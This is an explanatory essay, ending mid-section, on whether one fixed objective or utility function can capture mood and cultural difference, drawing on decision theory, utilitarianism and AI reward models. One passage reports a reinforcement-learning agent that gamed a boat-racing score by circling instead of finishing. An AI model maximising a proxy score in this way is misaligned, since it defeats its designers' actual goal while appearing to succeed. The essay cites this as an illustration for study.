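# Can a single fixed measure of desired outcomes capture human mood and cultural difference?

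## What a single measure of desired outcomes is

A measure of desired outcomes is a rule for ranking possible outcomes, so that someone deciding how to act can tell which to prefer. Governments use such rules to compare policies, hospitals use them to compare treatments, and engineers use them to train machines. Philosophers have long argued about whether one rule could rank everything worth wanting. A common objection is that if each outcome gets one fixed score, the score will be the same for a cheerful person and a grieving one, or for a family that jokes at funerals and a family that keeps silent, and anyone who follows it will treat these people the same way. Defenders of single measures answer that one rule can take mood and culture into account. Others hold that some values have no common measure, however much information the rule uses.

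Such a rule is called an objective function. It gives each possible outcome a value, and a decision-maker who adopts it looks for the option with the highest value. (Engineers often reverse the sign and look for the lowest value instead.) Most objective functions in practical use are scalar, meaning the value is a single number. Single numbers are attractive because they can always be ranked. Given any two, either one is larger or they are equal. *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective* (Kloumann and Tygert, 2020) points out that lists of numbers rarely have a natural order of this kind. If a blood test reports ten quantities, for example, someone has to decide how much each one counts before the results can show which of two patients is healthier.

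An objective function must also exist before the choice it is meant to guide. With hindsight, one can describe any course of events as maximizing a function that assigns 1 to whatever happened and 0 to everything else. Kloumann and Tygert dismiss such functions as useless because nobody could have acted on them.

Scalar measures are common in everyday life. A shop asks its customers to rate their satisfaction from 1 to 5. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the most widely used way to measure emotion is to ask people, for instance how upset they are on a scale from 1 to 5. A national happiness figure averages the answers of many people. Both rating and averaging lose information. Each respondent has to reduce a whole condition of life to one digit, and the average doesn't show how the answers are spread. A country where half the people answer 1 and half answer 5 gets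 the same figure as a country where everyone answers 3.

In artificial intelligence, a single measure can also shape what an agent does. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) discusses reinforcement learning, a method in which an AI agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Gabriel compares this to act utilitarianism, the moral theory that the right act is the one that produces the greatest happiness for the greatest number. He also describes an agent that learned to play a boat-racing game by maximising its score. It scored highly by driving in circles and never finished the race. The score was a well-defined single number, but it did not measure the outcome the designers wanted.

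### A joke or quiet sympathy

One example can illustrate most of the arguments. A woman visits a neighbour whose brother died some weeks ago. She could make the kind of joke they have always shared, or offer a few quiet words of sympathy. She does not know whether he will be cheerful that day or deep in grief. She is also unsure of his family's customs, since some cultures make room for laughter around a death and others consider it an insult to the dead.

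Birgit Koopmann-Holm, a German psychologist, was a graduate student in the United States when her grandmother died in Germany. In Santa Clara Magazine's *The Heart of Compassion*, she recalls that the sympathy cards from her new American acquaintances felt too upbeat and unlike anything her friends at home would have chosen. The senders meant well and presumably followed a rule that had worked among people they knew.

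### Three readings of "a single fixed measure"

If the visitor wants one fixed measure to decide by, she could mean a *context-blind measure*, which scores an outcome the same way whoever it affects and whatever their mood or setting. If sympathy scores above joking for the grieving neighbour, it also does for the cheerful one, and in every family.

She could instead mean a *context-dependent measure*, which is one unchanging function that takes mood and culture as inputs. If *a* is the act, *m* is the person's mood and *c* is the customs of the people around him, then a context-blind measure has the form V(*a*) and a context-dependent one has the form V(*a*, *m*, *c*). The function V stays the same from visit to visit, but the joke's score changes because *m* and *c* change.

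People often confuse a score that ignores context with a function that depends on it. Kloumann and Tygert argue that a doctor cannot reduce a patient's treatment to one health score, partly because the "normal" range for a test varies with the patient's history, way of life and special needs. This is an objection only to a score that ignores context, since a function could take the patient's history as an input. They also claim that nobody could feasibly amend a single score to cover every possible circumstance. That claim does apply to context-dependent functions, and it concerns how hard such a function would be to write.

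Finally, the visitor could mean value monism, the view that only one thing is good in itself and everything else that is good is good because of it. In *Monism and Pluralism about Value*, Heathwood (2015) describes the main candidates for what makes a life go well for the person living it: pleasure (hedonism), getting what one wants, and developing the excellences proper to a human being. Value pluralism holds that there are several basic values, none reducible to another. The philosopher Blum observes that monism was the dominant view for most of the history of philosophy, though only a few contemporary authors defend it.

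Heathwood separates the question of which things are good from the question of what makes them good. Monism answers the second question, so a monist can count friendship, music and health as goods, provided the same feature explains why each is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) notes, however, that "well-being" may be only a name for a group of things such as pleasure, health and a sense of achievement. If so, someone who says that only well-being matters is a monist in name only. A published well-being index may likewise combine several basic goods under one title.

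Someone can accept any of these readings while denying another. A hedonist, for example, believes in one basic good but has no reason to want a context-blind score for jokes. She judges a joke only by the pleasure or pain it causes, and the same joke pleases the neighbour on a cheerful day and hurts him on a bad one. Her theory's ranking of acts therefore depends heavily on context, but its way of counting feelings does not, since it gives equal pleasures equal weight, whoever feels them. Calling a measure "context-blind" means little until one says what it scores.

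A pluralist can accept a single scalar function. On the ordinary sort of pluralism that Heathwood describes, friendship and knowledge are separate basic goods, but both make a life better in the same sense of "better", so a pluralist can add them together. He can assign each good fixed points, which gives a context-blind measure, or use weights that shift with the person's mood and setting. The British philosopher G. E. Moore held a similar view. He recognised many good things and compared them by how much goodness each contained, while allowing that the amount a thing contributes can depend on what accompanies it. Heathwood classifies him as a pluralist, while the Stanford Encyclopedia classifies him as a monist at the most basic level. The disagreement is only about whether to count the kinds of good thing or the property of goodness that they share.

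The oddest combination is a single basic good that cannot be measured on a single scale. Heathwood quotes Franz Brentano, who ridiculed the idea that the pleasure of a good cigar, multiplied by 127 or by 1077, would equal the pleasure of hearing a Beethoven symphony. A hedonist who agrees with Brentano might say that cigars and symphonies improve a life in different ways. She is then a monist who rejects scalar measures, and she treats these pleasures as *incommensurable*, meaning that they cannot be placed on a common scale.

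Believing in one basic good also doesn't oblige anyone to calculate with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes the standard that makes an act right from the procedure a person should use to decide what to do. The visitor may do the most for her neighbour's happiness by relying on tact, without ever thinking about total happiness.

### Mood and the parts it plays

Writers on the subject usually distinguish moods from emotions by what they are about and how long they last. An emotion is about something and lasts seconds or minutes, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Emotion*, while a mood is typically about nothing in particular and lasts much longer. A trait is a stable disposition, such as a tendency to be anxious, and lasts longer still. Psychologists draw the same contrast between a person's *state*, how she is on one occasion, and her *traits*, how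 she tends to be across occasions.

These boundaries are less firm than they sound. The 1980 edition of the American psychiatric manual compared emotions to weather and moods to climate, but the Open Encyclopedia reports that a psychopathology textbook from the same year used the two words interchangeably. It also reports that the American Psychological Association now offers two definitions of mood, one of which describes it as short-lived. Grief is hard to classify under any of these schemes because it is about a particular loss but can last for months. *Affective Shifts*, a philosophical paper on mood and emotion, suggests that emotions "diffuse" into moods and that moods crystallise into emotions. For example, the neighbour's sorrow over his brother can spread into a low mood that isn't about anything in particular, and a photograph on the shelf can then turn it back into sorrow over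 him.

Mood can enter a measure in three ways. First, it can be *something to promote*. A hedonist and a mental health service that tracks its patients' mood both want people to feel better, so good mood is at least part of what each of them measures.

Mood can also be *a condition that changes what is good for someone now*. The British bereavement charity Sue Ryder says in *Humour and grief* that joking is a normal and often helpful part of grieving, but that some people find it very upsetting. Medical Xpress (2022) reports that researchers who study humour in bereavement advise checking with the grieving person before joking, because some are not ready. One bereaved person quoted there looked for cartoons and funny stories every day to get a break from grief. So knowing that the man is grieving is not enough to settle what the visitor should do. She also needs to know something about him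 in particular, on this afternoon, and a measure meant to guide her needs the same information as an input.

Mood can also distort what people report. A person in good spirits finds the same coffee better and recalls happier memories from the same past, and a person in low spirits does the reverse. When a survey asks about life as a whole, the person's current mood can push the answer up or down. Mood is then a source of error that a careful measurer tries to remove.

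Suppose the visitor makes her joke, and the neighbour later gives the visit the lowest possible mark. The joke may have made him feel worse, though he might have welcomed it on another day. Or he may have been so low that week that he would have given quiet sympathy the same mark. The visitor should learn something different from each of these three possibilities, but the mark doesn't distinguish between them. Correcting the mark for his low mood would be right if the mood only affected how he rated the visit. But if the joke hurt because of his mood, the correction would remove the information the visitor most needed.

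### How cultures differ

Families who behave differently at a death may still want the same things, because some differences in behavior come from differences in *factual belief*. According to The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, people in Bali mourn briefly and discourage tears, partly because they believe that tears falling on the body give the dead person a bad place in heaven and that long weeping burdens the soul with unhappiness. A mourner elsewhere who weeps freely may care just as much about how the dead fare but not believe that tears can harm them.

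Other differences are in *custom*, which can give the same act a different meaning. *Funerary Comedies in Contemporary Kinshasa* (2015) contrasts a new trade in paid comedians at the city's mourning gatherings with older funeral humour, in which the accepted jokers held particular social positions in relation to the deceased. In parts of West Africa, according to *Funerary Joking and Posthumous Applause*, families bound by an inherited "joking relationship" joke at each other's funerals to exalt life over death. Under customs like these, the visitor would need to know both the neighbour's culture and whether she herself is entitled to joke.

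People may also share a set of values but weight them differently. *Focusing on the negative* (Koopmann-Holm and Tsai, 2014) reports four studies comparing Americans with Germans. The Americans were keener to avoid negative feelings, and American sympathy cards dwelt less on the negative. In an experiment, participants chose a card for an acquaintance whose father had, hypothetically, just died. Across cultures, those in the "push negative away" condition were less likely to choose a card with negative content than those in the "pull negative closer" condition. Because the preference shifted in the same direction in both groups, the difference looks more like one of degree than a clash of basic values. However, the experiment only tested which card people would send and did not test which card would comfort the recipient.

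The deepest kind of difference would be in *basic values*. Members of one community might hold that honouring the dead matters for its own sake, even if it comforts nobody alive and the dead know nothing of it, while members of another see no point in a funeral beyond the comfort it gives. The two communities could agree on every fact and follow the same customs, and still disagree about whether a joke at a funeral was a good thing if it cheered the whole room but dishonoured the dead man. Whether real cultures differ in this way is an empirical question. It is separate from moral relativism, the view that moral claims are true or justified only relative to a culture or standpoint.

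From the doorway, the visitor can see only how people behave, so she would have to ask why a family is silent and dry-eyed. They might fear for the soul of the dead, be following a custom they no longer think about, or value composure more than her own family does.

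## The argument that a fixed score misses mood and culture

The visitor at the neighbour's door has to choose between a joke and quiet sympathy before she knows how he feels or what his family expects. Critics of fixed scores argue that a measure that ignores context will eventually lead her to the wrong choice, however carefully someone has set its numbers.

1. In two situations the same acts are available, but the right choice reverses. Joking is better than sympathy in one, and sympathy is better than joking in the other, because the people differ in mood or custom.
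2. A context-blind measure gives each act a single score, so it puts the two acts in the same order in both situations.
3. A person who follows a measure does whatever it ranks highest.
4. Therefore a person who follows a context-blind measure chooses wrongly in at least one of the two situations.

The reasoning is valid, and step 2 is true by definition. Giving the two acts equal scores does not solve the problem, because a visitor who then decides by tossing a coin will still joke with some grieving people. Only the claim that the right choice reverses is open to dispute.

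This claim is stronger than the observation that people differ. If cheerful people enjoy a joke far more than grieving people do, but both prefer it to sympathy, a visitor is right to joke with both. The claim also depends on what the measure scores. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) proposes that a reward model, a learned function that scores an AI system's answers, should give the same answer the same score for every user. That seems wrong for a joke about death, though it seems right for the answer to a sum.

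### What a blind score costs

Suppose people rate visits from 0 to 10, and 70 percent of the people the visitor meets are cheerful. The ratings below are invented.

| | Joke | Quiet sympathy |
|---|---|---|
| Cheerful (70 percent) | 9 | 4 |
| Grieving (30 percent) | 1 | 8 |
| Average over everyone | 6.6 | 5.2 |

A joke scores 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 1 = 6.6 on average, and sympathy scores 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 8 = 5.2, so a visitor who goes by the averages jokes with everyone. If she could tell the moods apart, she would joke with the cheerful and offer sympathy to the grieving, and her visits would average 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 8 = 8.7. The entire loss of 2.1 comes from the grieving, who each get a visit worth 1 instead of 8.

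The averages contain no error, so a larger survey wouldn't help. Changing the scores wouldn't help either, because whatever two numbers she uses, she will always joke, always sympathise (an average of 5.2) or toss a coin (an average of 5.9).

Choosing by average score can also leave the majority worse off, because the average depends on how strongly each group feels as well as on its size. The joke has the higher average only when more than seven people in twelve, about 58 percent, are cheerful. If 55 percent are cheerful, sympathy averages 5.8 and the joke 5.4, so the cheerful majority gets condolences worth 4 to them instead of a joke worth 9.

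The figure of 2.1 is also the most points the visitor should give up per visit to learn people's moods. Suppose the awkwardness of asking the neighbour how he is bearing up takes one point off each visit. If she asks and then acts on the answer, her visits average 7.7, which still beats 6.6. A context-blind measure could rank this first, provided that "ask, then act on the answer" is one of the acts it scores. A cheerful neighbour would rather have had the joke at once, so asking is still not best for him, but everyone now loses one point and nobody loses seven. The score itself still does not include mood, which affects the outcome through what the visitor does after asking.

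Meyer (2014), in *Inadvertent Algorithmic Cruelty*, describes how a Facebook advertisement inviting him to make a "Year in Review" album showed him a photograph of his daughter, who had died that year, against a party background. According to PBS, the feature chose pictures by popularity, so a sad photograph with many likes could displace a happier one. The number of likes does not show why people liked a picture. Meyer points out that it may be because the picture is hilarious or because it is heartbreaking.

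Meyer grants that the code worked for the overwhelming majority of users. The visitor's joke likewise has a good average, though a minority suffers for it. Meyer doubts that software can reliably detect who wants to look back on their year, but he thinks it could easily prompt users to choose. He wanted Facebook to offer a preview, show no picture until the user accepted, and let anyone who declined choose whether to hear about it again.

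### Whether the right choice really reverses

There is more evidence that people's reactions vary with mood and culture than that their preferences reverse. In the online survey behind *The Paradox of Music-Evoked Sadness*, 772 people rated how often they like to listen to sad music, from 1 for never to 7 for always. For times when they were sad, 54.4 percent answered 5 or higher, compared with 32.7 percent for times when they were in a positive mood. These ratings show that their liking for sad music shifted with mood, but not whether they preferred it to cheerful music, so they might have preferred the same kind of music in both moods.

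Research on sympathy cards comes closer to supporting the argument. Stanford News' *Stanford research* (2015) contrasts a black and white card that might read "In deep sadness" with a colourful one that might read "Love lives on". Koopman-Holm, Bruchmann and colleagues (2021), in *What constitutes a compassionate response?*, asked 152 Americans and 315 Germans how comforting it would be to receive various cards. Americans found cards with positive content more comforting than Germans did, and cards with negative content less comforting.

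That comparison between countries doesn't establish that they prefer different cards. If Americans gave the bright card 8 and the sombre card 3, while Germans gave them 6 and 5, the countries would differ in the direction the study found, but the bright card would still be the better choice for both.

*Compassion in Mexico and the United States* (Hernandez, Llerena and colleagues, 2025) reports, in its review of earlier work, that Americans consider positive cards more compassionate than negative ones, while Germans consider the negative ones more compassionate. If that is right, a charity that sent the same design to both countries would, on average, choose badly for one of them. But the finding is about which card people call compassionate, which may not be the card that helps a mourner most.

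The study's results look more like a difference of emphasis. The researchers asked 59 students in the United States and 55 in Mexico to describe the most compassionate response to someone who had just lost a loved one. Coders found that about 16 percent of the Mexican answers and 3 percent of the American ones involved sharing the mourner's feelings, while about 40 percent of the answers from each country included expressions of love and kindness.

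Grieving people also differ, as the advice to check before joking implies. *Digital Death Humour*, an article about jokes on death-related TikTok videos, cites research in which most bereaved spouses valued humour and laughter more than they had expected. It also describes widows who were deeply grateful that their friends kept joking with them, as long as the friends understood when and how. The invented rating of 1 would be badly wrong for these women.

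A measure that takes "grieving" as an input and always ranks sympathy first would be wrong for some grieving people, because two people in grief can need opposite things. Adding inputs can fix this, but people who match on every input may still need different things because of something the measure leaves out. The number of inputs a measure needs depends on how finely people's needs vary.

### A proof and what it assumes

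Many measures are more elaborate than one number per act. An AI system might first estimate how helpful, truthful and safe each possible action is, then multiply each estimate by a weight and add up the results. Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, prove that the argument applies to these measures too. They write **L**(*a*, *c*) for the list of estimates for action *a* in context *c*, and *w* for the weights. The score is then the weighted sum

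*s*(*a*, *c*) = *w* · **L**(*a*, *c*).

Suppose two actions, *a* and *b*, each have the same estimates in two contexts, *c*₁ and *c*₂. Suppose also that *a* is the right choice in *c*₁ and *b* is the right choice in *c*₂, because a strict constraint applies in only one context. The proposition is that no weights give the right answer in both contexts.

Identical lists have identical weighted sums, so the score ranks *a* and *b* in the same order in both contexts, whatever the weights. The correct orders are opposite, so the score is wrong in at least one context.

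The visitor might, for example, score the joke 6 for warmth and 8 for amusement, and sympathy 8 for warmth and 1 for amusement. One family's custom forbids laughter during mourning, and another's does not. If she uses the same scores and weights in both houses, she will either weight amusement heavily and offend the first family or weight it lightly and disappoint the second. She needs to record the custom as well, because adjusting the weights cannot capture it.

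This proof does not require the result to be a single number. A rule that took the same lists and returned a verdict, or another list, would also go wrong, because the lists leave out the fact that distinguishes the two contexts.

The proof also assumes that the estimates are the same in both contexts. If the visitor estimates how much comfort each act would give this neighbour today, her estimate for the joke falls when he is grieving, and the proposition no longer applies to her.

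Zhou and colleagues accept this limit. They say that a weighted score is adequate once it represents the facts that make the constraints apply, and that their result does not rule out a single score in principle. They treat whether a particular score is good enough as an empirical question. The score may take the context as an input, and it passes if it ranks actions much as people or institutions would, rarely breaks a constraint that applies, and does only slightly worse under stress tests.

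They also believe that some losses can't be offset by gains elsewhere, so no amount of helpfulness makes a privacy violation acceptable. This claim about values is separate from the proof, which works for any reversal, whatever its cause.

### Objections aimed at every single score

Kloumann and Tygert go further, arguing that no sophisticated algorithm that deals with people should rely on a single scalar objective alone, though they allow that a robot vacuum cleaner might work with one. They suggest that any one of their objections could be enough to support this conclusion. Most of these objections apply only to scores that ignore context, or to particular ways of using a score.

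The argument is based on differences between people, who hold different values and act differently on the values they share. This is a good reason not to give a joke the same score for everyone, but a fixed measure can take each person's values as an input.

Decisions that bind everyone are harder to score. Kloumann and Tygert note that some people want society's rules to treat northerners and southerners alike, while others want the two groups to earn the same on average. These aims often conflict. Even a measure based on full information about what everybody wants could leave open whose view should prevail. This makes any particular score hard to justify, though it doesn't show that no such score could exist.

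Another objection is that behaviour depends on history, because people tend to look for improvements close to where they already are. The United States, for example, keeps its customary units largely because switching would be painful. Kloumann and Tygert compare this to a climber who only steps upward and so gets stuck on a small hill. The comparison shows that people can miss the best outcome, but calling the hill small already ranks it below a higher one. A measure that ignored history would lead to bad advice, since how hard it is to change units depends on which units a country uses now. But history can also be an input to the measure, like the jokes the visitor and her neighbour have always shared.

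The memo also considers groups of people who want different things. A state of affairs is a *Pareto optimum* if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. There are usually many such states, and choosing among them is the question of fairness. Kloumann and Tygert are right that Pareto efficiency can't settle it. A scalar measure can still select one of these states, for instance by taking a weighted sum of everyone's gains. But someone has to justify the weights, even if the measure accounts for everyone's mood and culture.

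They also cite a surprising statistical result that James and Stein published in 1961. Someone who estimates three or more unrelated averages can reduce the total expected squared error by letting each estimate depend on the data for the others. One of the estimates may still get worse, much as the visitor's average of 6.6 includes some visits worth 1. This objection applies to any total, including one that depends on context. The theorem doesn't settle the moral question of whether it is wrong to let one person's gain offset another's loss.

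Two further objections concern how individuals choose. In a puzzle devised by the economist Maurice Allais, almost everyone prefers a certain $1 billion to a gamble with an 89 percent chance of $1 billion, a 10 percent chance of $2 billion and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Almost everyone also prefers a 10 percent chance of $2 billion to an 11 percent chance of $1 billion. Let *v*₀, *v*₁ and *v*₂ be the values of winning nothing, $1 billion and $2 billion. If people choose the option with the higher average value, their first preference implies that 0.11*v*₁ is greater than 0.10*v*₂ + 0.01*v*₀, and their second implies that it is smaller.

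No values for the prizes can explain both choices as maximising an average, but the puzzle doesn't rule out giving each gamble as a whole its own number. The puzzle also describes what people do, which may not be what they should do.

The other objection does apply to every scalar measure. A student might prefer Princeton to Stanford, Stanford to Yale, and Yale to Princeton. Kloumann and Tygert argue that this needn't be irrational, since the preferred university in each pair may be better on most of the student's criteria. Suppose she ranks them Princeton, Stanford, Yale for teaching, Stanford, Yale, Princeton for cost, and Yale, Princeton, Stanford for location. Two of the three criteria then support each preference in the circle. No fixed scores can reproduce the circle, because Princeton's score would have to be higher than itself, and learning more about her mood or culture wouldn't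 help while her preferences stayed the same. Such preferences leave her with no first choice among the three, and a defender of scalar measures has to say that they are a poor guide to what is best.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that blindness and circularity are separate sources of error in reward models fitted to many people's choices between pairs of answers. Such a model reduces each answer to a set of features and then scores the features. The paper compares it with an ideal model that knows exactly what share of people prefer each answer to each other one, and proves that the shortfall splits into two parts. One part comes from blindness, where the features are too coarse to distinguish answers that people judge differently, and the other from circularity, where no set of scores fits the combined preferences.

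In one example, two thirds of people prefer answer 1 to answer 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1. Under the standard formula that links scores to choices, a two-thirds majority requires a score gap of log 2, or about 0.69. The three gaps add up, so answer 1 would have to score about 2.08 more than itself, which is impossible. Richer features reduce the error from coarseness but can't remove the error from circular preferences, and they may reveal more circles by separating answers that the model had treated as identical.

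Yet Dong and colleagues also assume that each person has a numerical value for every answer. The circle appears only when they combine the preferences of people who disagree. A function that took the person as an input could in principle fit everyone, though it wouldn't help a system that must give them all the same answer.

Kloumann and Tygert rightly rule out scores assigned in hindsight, which would never be wrong. The visitor's measure has to rely on what she can learn beforehand, such as the neighbour's expression or what his sister tells her on the phone. When the right choice does reverse, the four steps prove that a measure without the relevant fact will fail someone, but they don't rule out a single function that is given the fact in time.

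## The reply that one measure can include mood and culture

Defenders of a single measure can accept everything the critics prove about scores that ignore context, because they can write the context into the measure. Let *m* stand for the neighbour's mood, from 0 for deep grief to 1 for good cheer. Let *c* be 1 if his family's custom allows laughter during mourning and 0 if it forbids it. The visitor could then use two invented formulas:

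*u*(joke, *m*, *c*) = 1 + 8*m* − 6(1 − *c*)

*u*(sympathy, *m*, *c*) = 8 − 4*m*

Together they make up one function. In a family that allows laughter, it reproduces the earlier ratings for a joke and for sympathy, which were 9 and 4 with a cheerful man and 1 and 8 with a grieving one. It also covers the moods in between, with the joke scoring higher than sympathy once *m* passes 7/12. In a family that forbids laughter, a joke scores only 3 even with a perfectly cheerful man, against 4 for sympathy, so joking is not the better choice in any mood.

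A fixed measure can therefore treat dissimilar people differently. The visitor still needs to know what the numbers mean, and why she should use their average when she is unsure of the man's mood.

### The utility theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern answered both questions in the 1940s. They considered a person's preferences among *lotteries*, which are options whose possible outcomes have known probabilities, and asked when those preferences amount to seeking the highest average of some quantity.

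A ranking of outcomes is not enough for this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of two gambles. The first has an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, which average 3. The second has an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5, which average 2.5. If the numbers only record a ranking, we can change the 5 to a 10, since that outcome stays at the top. The second gamble then averages 5, a higher average than the first.

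Lotteries provide the missing information about the gaps between outcomes. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. She finds a certain trip to Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam counts as 0 and Cardiff as 1, Bangkok counts as 3/4. On a scale where Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok is 4, which is still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

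The method works for anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms:

- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, she finds at least one to be as good as the other. She may find them equally good, but she may not decline to compare them.
- *Transitivity*: if she finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then she finds A at least as good as C.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
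- *Independence*: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a lottery that might yield A to the same lottery with B in A's place.

By the theorem, her preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some function *u* gives each outcome a number such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher average *u*. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which are also the only differences between the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

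Defenders also have an answer to the example of the student whose preferences among three universities run in a circle. If she holds a place at Yale, she should be willing to pay a little to swap it for Stanford, a little more to swap Stanford for Princeton, and a little more to swap Princeton for Yale. She would then be back at Yale, having paid three times. Philosophers call this a *money pump* and use it to argue that such preferences are irrational.

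The theorem guarantees only a function that summarises what a person prefers, whether or not her preferences are wise or kind. The function need not measure her happiness. The theorem also does not restrict what can be an outcome, so "a joke with a grieving man whose family forbids laughter" can have a different number from "a joke with a cheerful man whose family allows it".

### When value depends on the state of the world

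The chances in these lotteries are known, but the visitor has only her own beliefs about the neighbour's mood. In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage extended the theory to cases like hers. In his version, an act leads to a particular outcome in each possible state of the world. A person's choices among acts are supposed to reveal both how likely she thinks each state is and how much she values each outcome.

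One of Savage's axioms, State Neutrality, requires a person to rank outcomes in the same order whatever state the world is in. Someone who prefers lemonade on hot days and cocoa on cold ones seems to violate it. The usual remedy is to include the weather in the outcome, so that she ranks "lemonade in hot weather" and "lemonade in cold weather" separately.

This remedy creates a problem, because Savage's theorem also requires preferences among acts that pair states with outcomes in every possible way, including an act that leads to "lemonade in hot weather" if the day is cold. Likewise, the visitor would have to rank an act that leads to "a joke with a cheerful man" when the man is grieving. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that more detailed outcomes produce more of these nonsensical acts. A rival theory by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoids them, but under his theory a person's preferences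 may fit several different sets of beliefs.

Economists often leave the outcome as it is and instead let its value vary with the state, which they call *state-dependent utility*. They use it to study insurance, for example, because money may be worth more or less to someone after an accident. The visitor's formulas have this form if mood and custom are the states.

But choices alone no longer reveal what a person believes. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, illustrates this with a woman whose husband is paralysed by a neurological disease. She privately thinks he has a 10 percent chance of recovering within a year. She would also value extra money more if he recovered, because they could enjoy it together.

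Suppose each euro would be worth three times as much to her if he recovers. A bet that pays one euro if he recovers is then worth 0.10 × 3 = 0.30 to her, and a bet that pays one euro if he doesn't is worth 0.90 × 1 = 0.90. The second bet is worth three times as much as the first, as it would be to a woman who valued money equally in both cases and thought recovery had a 25 percent chance. The two women would make the same choices among all such bets, even though the second thinks recovery is much more likely.

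The same problem arises for any state-dependent utility. If *p*(*s*) is the probability of state *s* and *u*(*x*, *s*) is the value of outcome *x* in that state, then choices depend only on the product of the two. For any other probabilities *q*(*s*) that give every possible state some chance,

*p*(*s*) × *u*(*x*, *s*) = *q*(*s*) × [*p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*)] × *u*(*x*, *s*).

A person with beliefs *q* and the adjusted utilities therefore makes the same choices as the original person. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler develop a version of Savage's theory in which the probabilities are not unique.

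The wife's choices look ordinary. She prefers more money to less whether or not her husband recovers, so she satisfies State Neutrality, but Savage's method assigns her a belief of 25 percent, which she does not hold. Aumann (1987) raised the problem with Savage in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*. According to Tsakas, Savage admitted that it was serious but was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

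Some theorists see no problem, because the wrong belief still predicts the wife's bets correctly. But it is a problem for anyone trying to infer from people's behaviour how good a joke is for a grieving man, because the same behaviour can have different explanations. A visitor who jokes with her neighbour may be confident that he is cheerful, or she may have no idea how he feels but care more about making a good day better than about not upsetting him on a bad one.

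Tsakas proposes asking the wife to bet on something in which she has no stake. Suppose her husband is in a drug trial, with an even chance of getting the drug or a placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which he took, provided the drug has no side effects. Her bets on that question therefore reveal what she believes. Say they show that she would put the chance of a placebo at 20 percent if he recovered and at 60 percent if he did not. For these answers to fit the even chance she started with, her overall chance of recovery, *r*, has to satisfy

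0.2*r* + 0.6(1 − *r*) = 0.5,

which gives *r* = 0.25. That figure allows for the possibility that he got the drug. Her chance of recovery on the placebo is 0.2 × 0.25 ÷ 0.5, or 10 percent, which is what she believed before she heard of the trial. Her ordinary bets then show how much more she values money if he recovers.

Tsakas also describes a version of the method without a drug trial, in which a doctor predicts recovery but has an even chance of being a charlatan. A researcher could similarly tell the visitor that the neighbour's sister thinks he is cheerful today, but that there is an even chance she is guessing. So researchers can separate beliefs from values that vary with mood, but they have to do more than watch what people do.

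### Happiness as the one end

A defender still has to say what the function should measure. The classical utilitarians said happiness, meaning pleasure and the absence of pain. Jeremy Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) proposes judging an act by the intensity, duration and other features of the pleasures and pains it causes, added up over everyone it affects.

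Bentham listed 32 circumstances that change how much pleasure or pain the same cause produces in different people, including health, age, education, climate and religion. He also wrote an essay on how laws that suited England would have to change for Bengal. In his view, mood and custom are facts about what makes people happy, so they affect the best way to pursue happiness but don't change the goal.

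John Stuart Mill made the single scale harder to defend by arguing in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that some pleasures, such as those of the intellect and imagination, are better in quality than others. He considered one pleasure higher than another if people who know both would not give it up for any quantity of the other.

A single number can reproduce part of this. If Brentano's symphony counts as 2 and *n* cigars count as 1 − (1/2)ⁿ, one cigar is worth 0.5, two are worth 0.75, and no number of cigars reaches 1, let alone 2. But each cigar counts for less than the one before, even if it gives just as much pleasure, and Bentham's way of adding up pleasures does not allow that.

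The problem is worse when outcomes are uncertain. On this scale, a one-in-a-thousand chance of hearing the symphony is worth 0.002, so a person should prefer a single cigar to that chance. If Mill's judges would give up the cigar for any chance of the symphony, however small, their preferences violate continuity and no function of this kind fits them.

In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick kept the single scale and rejected Mill's separate ranking by quality. He argued that if pleasure is the only thing good in itself, a better pleasure can only be a more pleasant one. Someone who chooses the less pleasant experience because it is nobler must value nobility as well as pleasure.

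Mill's test also has trouble with culture. When the judges disagree, he lets the majority decide. Suppose most people who know both solemn and humorous funerals get a better kind of pleasure from the solemn ones. If their verdict settles the matter for everyone, the ranking will not fit a family that gets more from humorous funerals.

A further limit, which also applies to Bentham and Sidgwick, is that custom enters the measure only through its effects on people's feelings. Some communities may believe that honouring the dead matters even if it comforts nobody. A utilitarian counts the distress of relatives who overhear a joke at the funeral, but gives the dishonour itself no weight if nobody is distressed.

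The formal reply avoids this limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains that the description of an outcome can include whatever matters morally, such as the fact that the act was a lie. An outcome described as "a joke that dishonoured the dead" could then score badly even if everyone laughed. A defender who replies this way keeps the single function but gives up the claim that happiness is the only good.

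### Learning each person's preferences

Another way to include mood and culture is to measure what people prefer, whatever their reasons. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, defends this approach. Gardels, the editor of Noema Magazine, argued in an earlier essay that no single conception of the good life suits all times, places and peoples, and he relays Russell's response in *Human-Compatible AI*.

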